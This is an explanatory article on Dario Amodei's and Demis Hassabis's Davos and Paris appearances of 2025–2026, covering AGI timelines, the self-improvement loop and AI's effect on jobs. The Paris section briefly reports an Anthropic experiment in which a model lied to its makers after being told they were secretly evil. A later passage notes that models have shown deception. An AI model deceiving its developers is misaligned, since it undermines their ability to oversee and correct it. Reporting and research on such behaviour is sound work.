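# Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at Davos, 2025 and 2026

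## What was said where: the Davos appearances of 2025 and 2026

Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis run two of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems. Amodei, a former biologist, is chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He previously worked at Google Brain and at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 as vice president of research, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Hassabis, a neuroscientist by training, co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and now leads Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. His best-known scientific work is AlphaFold, a system that has predicted the three-dimensional structures of more than 200 million proteins and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Fortune (2026) reports that he is also applying it to drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, a Google spinoff.

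Google DeepMind and Anthropic compete for the same customers. DeepMind belongs to Google, one of the world's largest businesses, and can put its models straight into Google's products. Anthropic has no parent company and depends on investors and its own sales, which Amodei said had grown tenfold a year, to $10 billion in 2025.

Both men expect AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the World Economic Forum's podcast about their 2026 session, Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the Forum, explained AGI as a system that can understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a human's. Narrow AI, by contrast, is limited to specific tasks, such as playing Go. Larsen called the AI of early 2026 "jagged", meaning superhuman in some areas and very limited in others. Amodei and Hassabis each have their own, stricter definitions of AGI, and Amodei prefers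 the term "powerful AI" because "AGI" reminds him of science fiction.

### Davos, January 2025

The World Economic Forum, a Geneva-based non-profit, brings political and business leaders to the Swiss resort of Davos every January. Its 2025 meeting ran from 20 to 24 January, and Amodei and Hassabis did not appear on stage together there.

Amodei gave at least five talks and interviews that week. The first was at TIME magazine's dinner on 20 January, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, which Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg had attended. By TIME's account, Amodei put John D. Rockefeller's fortune in the late nineteenth century at about 1.5% of US GDP, said that Musk was now reaching that level, and feared that without intervention AI would make the concentration of wealth five or ten times more extreme. Taken literally, that means one fortune worth 7.5% to 15% of annual US GDP.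 He seems to have been guessing that concentration would rise rather than forecasting by how much.

On 21 January Amodei gave an interview to The Wall Street Journal. BGR's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude May Match Some Of ChatGPT's Key Features* names Joanna Stern as the interviewer. Much of the conversation was about products. Amodei described a "virtual collaborator", an assistant that would write and test code, draft documents, message colleagues and occasionally check in with its user. He suspected, but did not promise, that a very strong version would come in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. He also spoke to CNBC about whether AI progress was hitting a wall, in an interview that Weights & Biases' *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions* summarised on 22 January.

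At Zurich House, a venue outside the official programme, Amodei talked with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. The insurer Zurich sponsored the event and posted the interview on 29 January. Its *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) lists US leadership, export controls, energy consumption and living to 150 among the subjects.

Amodei's only known appearance on the Forum's own stage was in a 48-minute panel on 23 January. The speaker list in the World Economic Forum's *Technology in the World* includes Amodei, Mark Rutte, the secretary-general of NATO, and the heads of Salesforce, Uber and Pfizer. Ruth Porat, a senior executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, spoke for Google. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, moderated.

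On the panel, Amodei set out an idea from *Machines of Loving Grace*, his earlier essay on AI's benefits. Economists ask how much extra output one more unit of labour or capital brings, and Amodei asked the same about intelligence. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of copies of an AI better than humans at everything, and thought that even this would not solve all the world's problems at once. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025), he says the physical world, the time it takes to deploy anything, and the law would probably slow progress. For example, a new drug designed by such an AI would still need clinical trials.

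But he expected those brakes to loosen. Work that now needs a late-stage trial might move to an early-stage one, early-stage work might move into the test tube, and researchers could simulate more and more of the rest. On that basis he guessed that AI could bring a hundred years of progress in biology in five or ten years, though he called this "not a very exact science". He added that a century of ordinary research might well double the human lifespan, so AI might get there in five to ten years. Lifespan is an awkward example, because confirming that people live twice as long would mean waiting for them to do so. Amodei's claim was about areas like biology, but a caption on the Forum's website (Moskvitch, 2025) extends it to all of science.

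Thompson then asked about democracy, the subject on which Amodei's essay was least hopeful. Amodei argued that a dictator's need for people to carry out orders has always limited how bad a dictatorship can get. Ten million virtual minds, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, could remove that limit by running a surveillance state without those people. Abroad, they might direct drone fleets or analyse intelligence well enough to give autocracies a military edge. Thompson asked whether the danger lay in dictatorships making better use of AI or in something about the technology that destabilises democracies. Amodei said it was both. To counter the second danger, he suggested using AI to improve public services, help citizens deliberate and, carefully, make justice more uniform.

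Porat agreed about public services, but her main answer was that the West had to stay ahead. She put its lead at a year or more in both models and chips, and said the gap was narrowing. Her answer addresses the foreign half of Amodei's worry but does little for the domestic half, because a lead over China doesn't limit what a government does with AI at home. Rutte was more cheerful, and thought AI was on balance good news for Western democracy because it gives people access to so much information. He blamed the drift of voters to the extremes on centrist parties' failure to deal with migration and climate policy.

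Digital Watch wrongly reports in its summary of this panel that Amodei warned that AI could increase inequality and disagreed with Porat about it. The transcript below the summary contains no such exchange, and Thompson asked only Porat about inequality. Amodei gave his warning about wealth at the TIME dinner three days earlier.

On a different panel, Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025 and that Isomorphic Labs was working to cut drug discovery from a decade or more to "weeks or months", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025). He missed that date. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the company's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing and that it now hoped to begin human trials at the end of 2026. One missed target at one company is weak evidence, but it fits Amodei's claim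 that the physical world is the slow part.

### Paris, February 2025

The two men held their first joint conversation in Paris a few weeks later, during an international AI summit and the day after US Vice President JD Vance spoke there. Minton Beddoes, who moderated, later joked that it got most attention for the seating, with both men on a tiny love seat and her alone on an enormous sofa.

The mood at the summit was more anxious than at Davos. Amodei had called the summit's declaration a missed opportunity and regretted that governments had discussed the dangers less than they had at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In the transcript published by Gee (2026) in *Letters #314/315*, he describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to have friendly, pro-human values and then told it that its makers were secretly evil. The model started lying to them. Amodei took this as a sign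 of how unpredictable such systems are, but he said that persuading the world would take evidence ten times stronger, which might not exist.

Hassabis named two risks, people who use AI to do harm and systems that get out of control or have the wrong goals. He also thought AI was overhyped in the near term and underappreciated in the longer term. Minton Beddoes asked whether they worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried about it all the time. Amodei said almost every decision felt "balanced on the edge of a knife", because building too slowly could hand victory to authoritarian countries and building too fast could bring on the dangers Hassabis had described. Both wanted new international institutions to share the responsibility.

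### Davos, January 2026

Minton Beddoes introduced "The Day After AGI", held on Tuesday 20 January 2026, as a sequel. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) lists it from 12:30 to 13:00, which was 13:30 to 14:00 local time, since Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum Annual Meeting 2026 at Davos* (2026) gives all times in UTC. SmarterX's *The World's Top AI Leaders Just Issued Their Starkest Warning Yet* gives the length as 31 minutes. Minton Beddoes questioned the two men in turn rather than having them give speeches, took one question from the floor and asked each for a closing prediction.

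She began with the forecasts they had made in Paris, then turned to the commercial race. A year earlier, she said, Google DeepMind had seemed to lag behind OpenAI, and now OpenAI had declared a "code red". Hassabis credited the recovery to having many strong researchers and to the return of a start-up mentality. Asked whether a company without a rich parent company could last until the revenues came in, Amodei replied with Anthropic's sales figures. They then discussed the self-improvement loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, followed by Amodei's forthcoming essay, jobs, and whether governments were ready.

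Discussing the risk of a popular backlash, Hassabis called people's fears reasonable and criticised his own industry for doing too little work like AlphaFold. He said the leading companies had to demonstrate such benefits instead of talking about them. The conversation then turned to China, chip exports and a slower pace of development.

Minton Beddoes also pointed out that models had proved capable of deception over the past year. Amodei replied that Anthropic had been documenting such behaviour and was trying to correct it with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He rejected "doomerism", the view that disaster is certain or the most likely outcome. Hassabis thought the technical problem was very tractable if researchers had enough time and worked together.

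In a question from the floor, a co-founder of Starcloud, a company building data centers in space, suggested that the best argument for doomerism was the Fermi paradox. The galaxy seems old and large enough for other civilisations, yet we see none, perhaps because their own technology destroys them. Hassabis answered that in that case we should see the AIs that outlived their makers, or at least the giant structures they built. He guessed that the hardest step for life had been the evolution of multicellular organisms, which is already behind us. His reply counts against AIs that destroy their makers and then spread through space, but it does little to rule out civilisations that destroy themselves and leave nothing visible behind.

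Quotations from the session need some care because the Forum made its transcript with speech-recognition software and warns of errors. Digital Watch's transcript is a little fuller, but the summary above it wrongly attributes Amodei's argument for limits on chip sales to both men. It also credits Amodei with Hassabis's remark that a slower pace would be "better for the world".

Both men gave other interviews in Davos that week. Hassabis talked to Emily Chang at Bloomberg House for 26 minutes on 20 January. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he disagreed there with Elon Musk, with the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, and with Amodei's forecast about jobs. The same day he told the journalist Alex Heath that Google had no plans for advertisements in Gemini (Heath, 2026). They also discussed robotics, brain-computer interfaces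 and the deal to put Gemini behind Apple's Siri, according to Sources' *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*. On 21 January he repeated the point about advertisements to Ina Fried at Axios House, and in Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026) he cautions that rushing them in could damage users' trust. He spoke to Semafor about the shortages holding AI back in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, and Albergotti (2026) covers the same subject. He also told India's Economic Times about a coming "radical abundance", a phrase repeated in Telecomlive's *AGI should lead to fresh understanding of how the world works* (2026).

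Amodei's 25-minute Bloomberg interview was also dated 20 January. In it, he said AI's cognitive ability was doubling every four to twelve months, depending on the measure, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026). He also spoke to The Wall Street Journal again. Chiang notes in *Read With Me* that Amodei contrasted AI companies led by scientists with those led by entrepreneurs and pressed governments to prepare.

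### From the benefits to the risks

On the 2025 panel, Amodei talked mostly about benefits until Thompson asked him about democracy. A year later, Minton Beddoes invited him to preview a new essay about the risks, which he had written on vacation. He said his view had not changed and that he had written the hopeful essay first only because it was "easier and more fun to write".

Amodei framed his new essay with a scene from the film *Contact*. An international panel is choosing someone to meet an alien civilisation, and a candidate says that if she could ask the aliens only one question, it would be how they got through their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei thought humanity was entering that stage. He said that building AI had been inevitable ever since people began working with fire, but that how people handle it was not. He listed the questions for the next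 few years: how to control autonomous systems smarter than any human, how to stop individuals from using them for bioterrorism, how to stop states from misusing them, what to do about the economic effects, and what everyone had failed to think of. He said people should be giving almost all their effort to these questions. Later in the session, Hassabis said *Contact* was one of his favourite films too.

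*Live from Davos 2026*, the Forum's live report (Markovitz, Letzing and colleagues, 2026), used the line from this passage about "knocking on the door" of incredible capabilities. It presented the line as excitement and noted that the next few years would be critical for regulation. In the transcript, the line leads straight into the list of dangers.

Amodei published the essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", on 26 January, six days after the session. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) found most of the warnings familiar, though sometimes starker and with shorter timelines, and thought the remedies were more newsworthy. He also considered the essay partly marketing, because it repeatedly presents the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for Claude as a protection against several of the risks.

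The record from 2025 supports Kahn on the warnings. Amodei had made the argument about dictatorship on the January panel, and in Paris he had talked about bioweapons and models that deceive their makers. He had since become more urgent and more willing to say what should be done. At the TIME dinner he had spoken only of "intervention" against extreme wealth. In the essay he proposed a progressive tax, possibly aimed specifically at AI companies, and warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

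## How soon human-level AI will come

On the Davos panel of January 2025, Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted by Digital Watch). In Paris a few weeks later, he guessed that 2026 or 2027 would bring a model able to do anything a person can do remotely, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields, on tasks lasting from minutes to months.

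Minton Beddoes opened "The Day After AGI" by asking Amodei whether he stood by his earlier prediction. He didn't think it would be "that far off". Later in the session he said AI that beats humans at everything was one to two years away (early 2027 to early 2028), or maybe a little longer. He could easily see it taking a few years but found it very hard to see it taking more. According to Semafor, he argued in "The Adolescence of Technology" that powerful AI could be two years away.

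Amodei also made a nearer-term forecast about software. Some Anthropic engineers had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought a model might be six to twelve months away from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. In the Fortune article *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) reported this as a prediction that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, leaving out the "might" and changing "most, maybe all" to "all".

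Hassabis's estimates are less consistent. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away. In Paris he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within five years, "so perhaps by the end of the decade". At Davos a year later he was "still on the same kind of timeline", but in the same half hour he also described his timelines as five to ten years.

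Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Five to ten years from January 2026 is 2031 to 2036. If he meant that AGI would probably arrive in that range, he can't also give even odds that it arrives before the range begins. The figures fit only if he thinks the odds reach 50% at five years and near certainty at ten. Even then, his forecast had slipped by about a year since Paris. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports the same five to ten years from another of his Davos interviews and adds "at the earliest", which would push the date later still. Probably he was speaking loosely, and the 50% figure is the better guide to what he believed.

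### Two definitions

The two men's timelines differ partly because they are forecasting different things. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In Paris he asked for a system that could have invented general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, or could invent a game as beautiful as Go instead of just playing it brilliantly. He told Kantrowitz that AGI would also have to be consistent, which rules out the "jagged" kind of AI that Larsen described. At Davos in 2026 he added working robots to his requirements.

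Suppose a system works entirely through an internet connection, writes software, proves theorems and designs drugs as well as the best people in those fields, and can stick with a project for months. It plausibly meets Amodei's definition, which covers remote work in many fields. But it fails Hassabis's, both because it takes its problems from other people and because it can't get a robot to load a dishwasher.

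A scientist can reach the level of a Nobel laureate without inventing theories, as Hassabis did. He won his prize for AlphaFold, which solved a problem that other scientists had posed. In a talk at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he recalled first hearing about protein folding as a student, from a friend who kept calling it the most important problem in biology. Still, "everything a human can do", taken strictly, includes inventing theories, so robotics is the clearer difference. But in July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, defined AGI by the cognitive capabilities of the brain and left robots out.

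### The self-improvement loop

Amodei's dates depend on a particular mechanism. A lab builds a model that is good at coding and at AI research. Its staff use that model to write the software and run the experiments for the next one, which therefore arrives sooner. The next model is better at the same work, so the one after it arrives sooner again. The loop is "closed" when no step needs a person. (In the introduction to the World Economic Forum's podcast, Larsen explained closing the loop as an AI system acting, observing the results and adapting. That describes how a single AI agent works, and it isn't what Amodei and Hassabis were arguing about.)

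Amodei granted that AI can't speed up every part of building a new model, and he named chips, chip manufacturing and training time as limits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new model takes 100 weeks, with 60 spent on coding and research and 40 on waiting for chips and training. If AI made the coding and research ten times faster, the 60 weeks would become 6 and the total would fall to 46, so the lab would build models a little more than twice as fast.

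If AI then made the coding and research infinitely fast, the total would fall only from 46 weeks to 40. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. As some steps get faster, the others come to take up most of the total time. To go much faster, AI would have to shrink the 40 weeks, for instance by discovering how to train an equally good model with less computing power. That is a research problem, so a good enough AI researcher might make progress on it. The example also leaves out how much better each new model is than the last, and a lab could use its faster research to make bigger improvements in the same time. But it shows why a lab could automate all of its programming and only double its rate of progress.

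Minton Beddoes asked whether the loop would close, or whether AI would be a normal technology in which followers can catch up. Hassabis was sure AI would not be a normal technology, but he said it was unknown whether the loop would fully close, and he thought closing it might require AGI in some domains. If it does, the closed loop can't be what produces AGI in those domains.

At the end of the session she asked what would have changed by the time the three of them met again. According to the transcript published by Gee, Amodei told people to watch how AI systems building AI systems turned out, since that would decide whether there were a few more years to go or "wonders and a great emergency" right ahead. Hassabis agreed, and named two other advances that might be needed if self-improvement wasn't enough: world models, which let a system predict how its surroundings will behave, and continual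 learning, which lets it keep learning after training.

### Verifiable tasks and missing ingredients

Hassabis had three reasons for expecting a longer wait. The first was that answers are harder to check in some fields than in others. A computer can quickly run a program or check a proof, so an AI system can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. A chemist may have to make a predicted compound and test it to find out whether it behaves as hoped. Hassabis also mentioned "NP-hard domains" as places where answers are difficult to verify, which is a slightly odd example because many NP-hard problems have answers that are slow to find but quick to check.

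Hassabis's own career supports his point about the value of a clear score. At Stanford he said that DeepMind had started with games partly because they have clear objectives. Its first system, which learned the Atari game Pong from only the pixels on the screen, went months without winning a point, then won one, and before long was winning whole games. Protein folding suited the same approach because the system could learn from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment.

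But this argument weakens the idea that AI will soon master all of science more than it weakens the case for the self-improvement loop. The loop needs AI to be good at AI research, not chemistry, and an experiment in AI research means training a model and measuring how well it performs. Small experiments are quick, but the largest are slow and expensive, so the 40 weeks in the example still apply to them. A lab might therefore close the loop for software and small experiments long before AI could do the work of a good laboratory chemist. Hassabis more or less conceded this when he told Minton Beddoes that he could "definitely see that working" in coding and mathematics, but he questioned how far engineering and mathematics alone could go towards solving the natural sciences.

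Hassabis thought that coming up with the right question, theory or hypothesis was much harder than solving a problem someone else had set, and he called it the highest level of scientific creativity. He didn't think it was impossible for AI, but he thought there might be "one or two missing ingredients".

He named different gaps in different interviews. In a later Davos talk that Kahn reports, he listed learning from just a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He told his other Davos interviewer that today's AI has a "goldfish brain" because it can look something up, but the model doesn't change and the knowledge is gone after the session. He also complained that models treat everything in front of them as equally important, which heise explains is inefficient and expensive. These are more than one or two gaps, though a single breakthrough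 could fill several. Reasoning, planning and long-term memory had also been on the list he gave in January 2025, and all three remained after a year of what he called remarkable progress.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further than Hassabis that week. He argued that large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and Gemini, will never reach human-level intelligence, even with improvements. He said they had succeeded "because language is easy". In his view, the physical world is harder, so an AI can pass the bar exam but nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

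People plan by predicting what their actions will lead to, and LeCun thinks language models can't do the same because they have no model of the world. He couldn't imagine building AI agents without that ability. He had left Meta the previous November to found AMI Labs, which aims to develop world models from video by predicting objects and concepts instead of pixels. Like Amodei and Hassabis, he has a company whose success depends on his being right.

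Hassabis shares some of LeCun's diagnosis, since world models were on his own list of things that may have to work, but he wants to add to current systems, whereas LeCun wants to replace them. Hassabis gave the best reply to LeCun in his Stanford talk, though he didn't mention LeCun. He said the one scientific surprise of the past fifteen years was how well a system could learn language from the internet without acting in the world. He suggested that language is more tied to reality than linguists had thought. He also thought that some of the connection comes through training, because the people who rate a model's answers live in the real world, and a little of what they know ends up in the model.

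That is a hypothesis, and it doesn't show that language alone is enough. LeCun's remark about agents now looks less accurate. Hassabis told the same audience that in 2026 agents and tool use had become useful in people's work, though it was still early. Either agents need less foresight than LeCun supposed, or language models have learned more of it than he thinks.

### What happened to the forecasts

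In Paris, Amodei had said he would consider his timeline on track if, by the end of 2025, AI was raising the total factor productivity of producing AI systems by 50% or even 100%. Total factor productivity is the output from a given amount of inputs, here mainly researchers' time and computing power. If the gain was much smaller, he would start to think there was a substantial chance that Hassabis's slower timeline was right.

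If speed is a rough stand-in for productivity, the earlier example implies that passing the test would require AI to make about 37% of the work ten times faster for a 50% gain, or about 56% for a doubling. On stage at Davos three weeks after the deadline, Amodei gave no figure, and Minton Beddoes didn't ask for one. He talked about the engineers who had stopped writing code. This suggests a gain, but they may now spend the time checking code, and only the final output counts towards productivity. Amodei presumably thought he had passed the test, since he had hardly lengthened his forecast.

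The window for his software forecast runs from July 2026 to January 2027. By mid-2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, four years after models could barely write a coherent line. So he was right about the direction and roughly right about the speed. But writing most of the code is less than doing most of the job, which also includes deciding what to build and fixing it when it breaks.

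None of this does much to settle Amodei's disagreement with Hassabis, who had also expected coding to go first. In the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had long failed to prove, but these proofs don't do much to settle it either, because Hassabis had said mathematics was the other field where he could see self-improvement working. In Paris he had hoped for a system that could propose a really interesting conjecture, not just solve one. Even a proof of the most famous conjecture in the world falls short of that, because a person posed the conjecture.

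This may be too strict, because a hard proof can require ideas that nobody has had before, and mathematicians often value those ideas more than the result. Hassabis himself recognizes degrees of creativity. He says AlphaGo found strategies that people had not found in more than two thousand years of playing Go, and he considers them a real novelty but not the highest level of creativity. A proof built on new ideas belongs somewhere between a brilliant move and that highest level, because someone else still chose the problem.

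### Hassabis moves closer

Even so, Hassabis's timeline got shorter. At Stanford he put AGI at 2030, plus or minus a year, saying that several things he had expected later were already coming together. In July he called it "probably only a few short years away". In August he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, links the change to a restructuring after model delays and prominent departures. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes him calling AGI "close at hand". By October he expected it in two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

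Amodei's mid-2026 forecast came with a condition. If scaling laws hold for another year or two, he wrote, powerful AI is likely. Scaling laws are the observed pattern in which models become more capable, at a predictable rate, as labs use more computing power to build them. Converted into calendar dates, and with each man using his own definition, the forecasts look like this:

| When | Amodei | Hassabis |
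|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | 2028 to 2030; 50% by about 2030 |
| January 2026 | Early 2027 to early 2028, or a little later | 2031 to 2036; 50% by about 2030 |
| Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling holds | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In January 2026, the latest dates in Amodei's and Hassabis's forecasts were eight years apart. By October, Hassabis's range began a few months after Amodei's ended. Nearly all of the change came from Hassabis, while Amodei's latest date moved back by about half a year. Amodei's original forecast runs until the end of 2027, so it's too early to call it wrong.

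The convergence is some evidence for Amodei's view, since Hassabis, the more cautious of the two, moved towards him after watching the same year of progress. But it isn't strong evidence, because both men see much the same research and both lead companies that benefit when investors believe AGI is near. Hassabis complained at Stanford that some of his peers were far too certain in public, and wondered whether raising money was part of the reason. Kanchwala adds that the two men's definitions differ, and that agreeing on a number doesn't make it right.

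In Paris, Hassabis called testing for AGI "the big question". He later proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The result would be easy to mark because physicists know the right answer, but the test would be harder to run. A few stray documents from after 1915 could give the theory away, and there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little training text.

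The choice of year also makes the test easier to meet than Hassabis's definition. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and he had used that principle to predict that gravity bends light. A system trained up to that date would not have to come up with the central question, because Einstein had already posed it.

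## What AI will do to jobs

Amodei's best-known forecast is that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He made it in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 28 May 2025, so the period runs from mid-2026 to mid-2030. He was referring to junior jobs in fields like technology, finance, law and consulting. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would stick with the forecast.

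In Fortune that week, Kahn reported Amodei as saying that 50% of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. This omits "entry-level", which extends the forecast to senior staff such as law firm partners, and changes "could" to "would", which makes it sound certain.

Amodei had raised the worry months before the number appeared in May 2025. At TIME's Davos dinner that January, he asked what his "virtual collaborators" would mean for "the human economy". The next day he told The Wall Street Journal that within two or three years AI models would gradually become better than people at almost everything. He expected people to adapt at first by developing skills that complement AI, according to The Decoder. After that, he thought, society would have to discuss how to organise its economy and how people would find meaning.

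The loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs probably can't account for the upper end of Amodei's unemployment forecast. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from 4.2%, its level in June 2026, to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work. For half of all entry-level white-collar jobs to equal 10 million, there would have to be 20 million of them, or about one US job in eight, which is possible if the category is defined broadly. But 20% unemployment would put about 27 million more people out of work. Junior office jobs alone could hardly supply that many, so AI would have to replace experienced workers too.

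### A lag, and then a rush

Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer, yet he gave junior office jobs up to five years. At Davos, he noticed this discrepancy and attributed it to the time companies take to adopt a technology. In another interview that week, he said start-ups were adopting AI much faster than large, traditional firms.

Workers also change occupations. Amodei pointed out that 80% of people used to farm, and that when machines took over farming, people moved into factories and later into offices. He expected some of this to happen again. But AI keeps improving while people retrain, and he feared that in one to five years the change would "overwhelm our ability to adapt".

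The farming example is reassuring only if displaced workers have other jobs to move into. People who left farming did so over generations, and they found factory work that machines couldn't yet do. Amodei doubts that AI will give workers that much time or leave them such jobs. In "The Adolescence of Technology" he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", meaning that it could learn the new jobs as well as the old ones. But he expected AI to take longer to replace physical work, because robotics is advancing more slowly.

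### Growth without jobs

Amodei gave the fullest account of AI's economic effects to The Wall Street Journal in January 2026. He said AI's "signature" would be very fast growth with high unemployment and inequality. According to the transcript Chiang published, he said growth of 5% or 10% alongside 10% unemployment had never happened but wasn't logically inconsistent. He had described a more extreme version to Axios, with cancer cured, 10% growth, a balanced budget and 20% of people without jobs.

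His logic is right, and it gives a way to check the forecast. If the economy grows by 5% in a year while people work fewer hours in total, output per hour has to rise by more than 5%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the actual rise at 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, near the bottom of its range for the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, but Axios attributed the government's upward revision to consumer spending and to investment driven by the AI build-out. Building data centers creates work, so this isn't yet the kind of growth Amodei described.

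Amodei wanted governments to start by measuring the change, since policy would otherwise be "blind". Anthropic publishes an Economic Index of what people use Claude for, but governments hold data that companies don't. He then wanted governments to help people adapt within their jobs or move to new ones. He thought governments would eventually have to share out the gains, and that they should worry less about discouraging growth. His nightmare was a "zeroth world" of about 10 million people, mostly in Silicon Valley, whose economy grows by 50% a year while everyone else's is left behind.

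In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. Axios thought this could raise trillions of dollars. A 3% tax would raise $1 trillion in a single year only if those revenues exceeded $33 trillion, more than the whole US economy produced in 2025. On its 2025 revenue, Anthropic would have paid about $300 million.

By June 2026 Amodei was proposing more measures, including wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thought a large share of workers would probably need long-term support such as a universal basic income. He was willing to accept some inefficiency from the milder measures to gain time.

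### Hassabis's case

Hassabis, by contrast, expected that for about the next five years AI would disrupt some jobs, as breakthrough technologies usually do, and create others that were more valuable and perhaps more meaningful. But he thought 2026 would bring the first effects on junior jobs and internships, and he thought he could feel a slowdown in hiring at his own company.

Hassabis advised undergraduates to become "unbelievably proficient" with AI tools, which are nearly free. He said even the people who build the models are too busy to explore everything they can do, so a student who explores them might learn more than in a traditional internship. That may be true, but an internship also gives an employer a reason to hire someone, and a tool that everyone has can't do that so easily. If firms hire fewer juniors, they will also have fewer experienced people to promote later, a risk that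 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy PwC raised in IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* (2026).

Hassabis said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory", and he was surprised that so few economists were working on it. He thought there might be enough wealth for everyone, but he wasn't sure the institutions existed to distribute it fairly. He thought income might be easier to settle than the meaning and purpose many people get from their jobs. He was optimistic about that too, because people already devote themselves to art and extreme sports without needing an economic reason. He told Bloomberg that the world would need "some new great philosophers".

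Amodei had asked the same question about meaning a year earlier. In his June 2026 essay, he called meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than income, and mentioned that people still devote their lives to chess and Go even though machines play better.

### More than a difference about dates

Amodei suggested on stage that he and Hassabis might be saying the same thing, apart from their timelines for AGI. Hassabis had also said that they differed slightly on timescales. But when Bloomberg asked him about Amodei's five-year forecast for entry-level jobs, he answered, "my view on that would be a lot longer". Stellar Moments, which quotes him, also gives his reason: an AI that can do 95% of a task still needs someone to do or check the rest, so a company can't simply hand the task over.

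That is a disagreement about what AI can do to jobs before it reaches AGI. Amodei's window for job losses opened in mid-2026, but the earliest date he gave at Davos for AI that beats people at everything was early 2027. So he must think that weaker systems can already replace some junior staff. The 95% argument doesn't rule this out. If checking work takes much less time than doing it, one person can check what several people used to do, and the employer needs fewer people, though it still needs some.

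Still, part of the gap comes from their different timelines, and that part has shrunk. Hassabis's October 2026 forecast for AGI would put the start of his "uncharted territory" no later than late 2029, before Amodei's window closes. It's harder to say when Hassabis expects the benefits. In June 2025, shortly after Amodei's warning, Fortune (2025) quoted Hassabis as expecting an era of "maximum human flourishing" to begin in 2030. By February 2026, Fortune was describing the next decade as a possible period of shakeout and adaptation before the renaissance he promised.

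### Doubts at Davos

Minton Beddoes objected that AI had not yet had a discernible effect on employment. US unemployment had risen, but according to the studies she had seen, this was because companies had hired too many people after the pandemic. If anything, she said, firms were hiring people to build AI. She also raised the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed, so any job taken over by a machine is lost for good.

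Amodei replied that he had never claimed AI was already having an effect on jobs when he made the forecast. He now saw perhaps the beginnings of one in software. He could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior and then fewer intermediate staff, and the company was considering how to handle that sensibly. Anthropic is an early adopter of its own product, so its experience may be a poor guide to how soon an insurer or a law firm will follow.

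Other executives at Davos disagreed with one another almost completely. In Shontell (2026), *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout will be*, one Big Tech executive called AI a human "substitute" that could take nearly every job in turn, while a start-up chief executive expected it to create more jobs than it replaces. An Asian technology executive expected jobs to fall steeply and then rise steeply. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, thought the worry was overblown.

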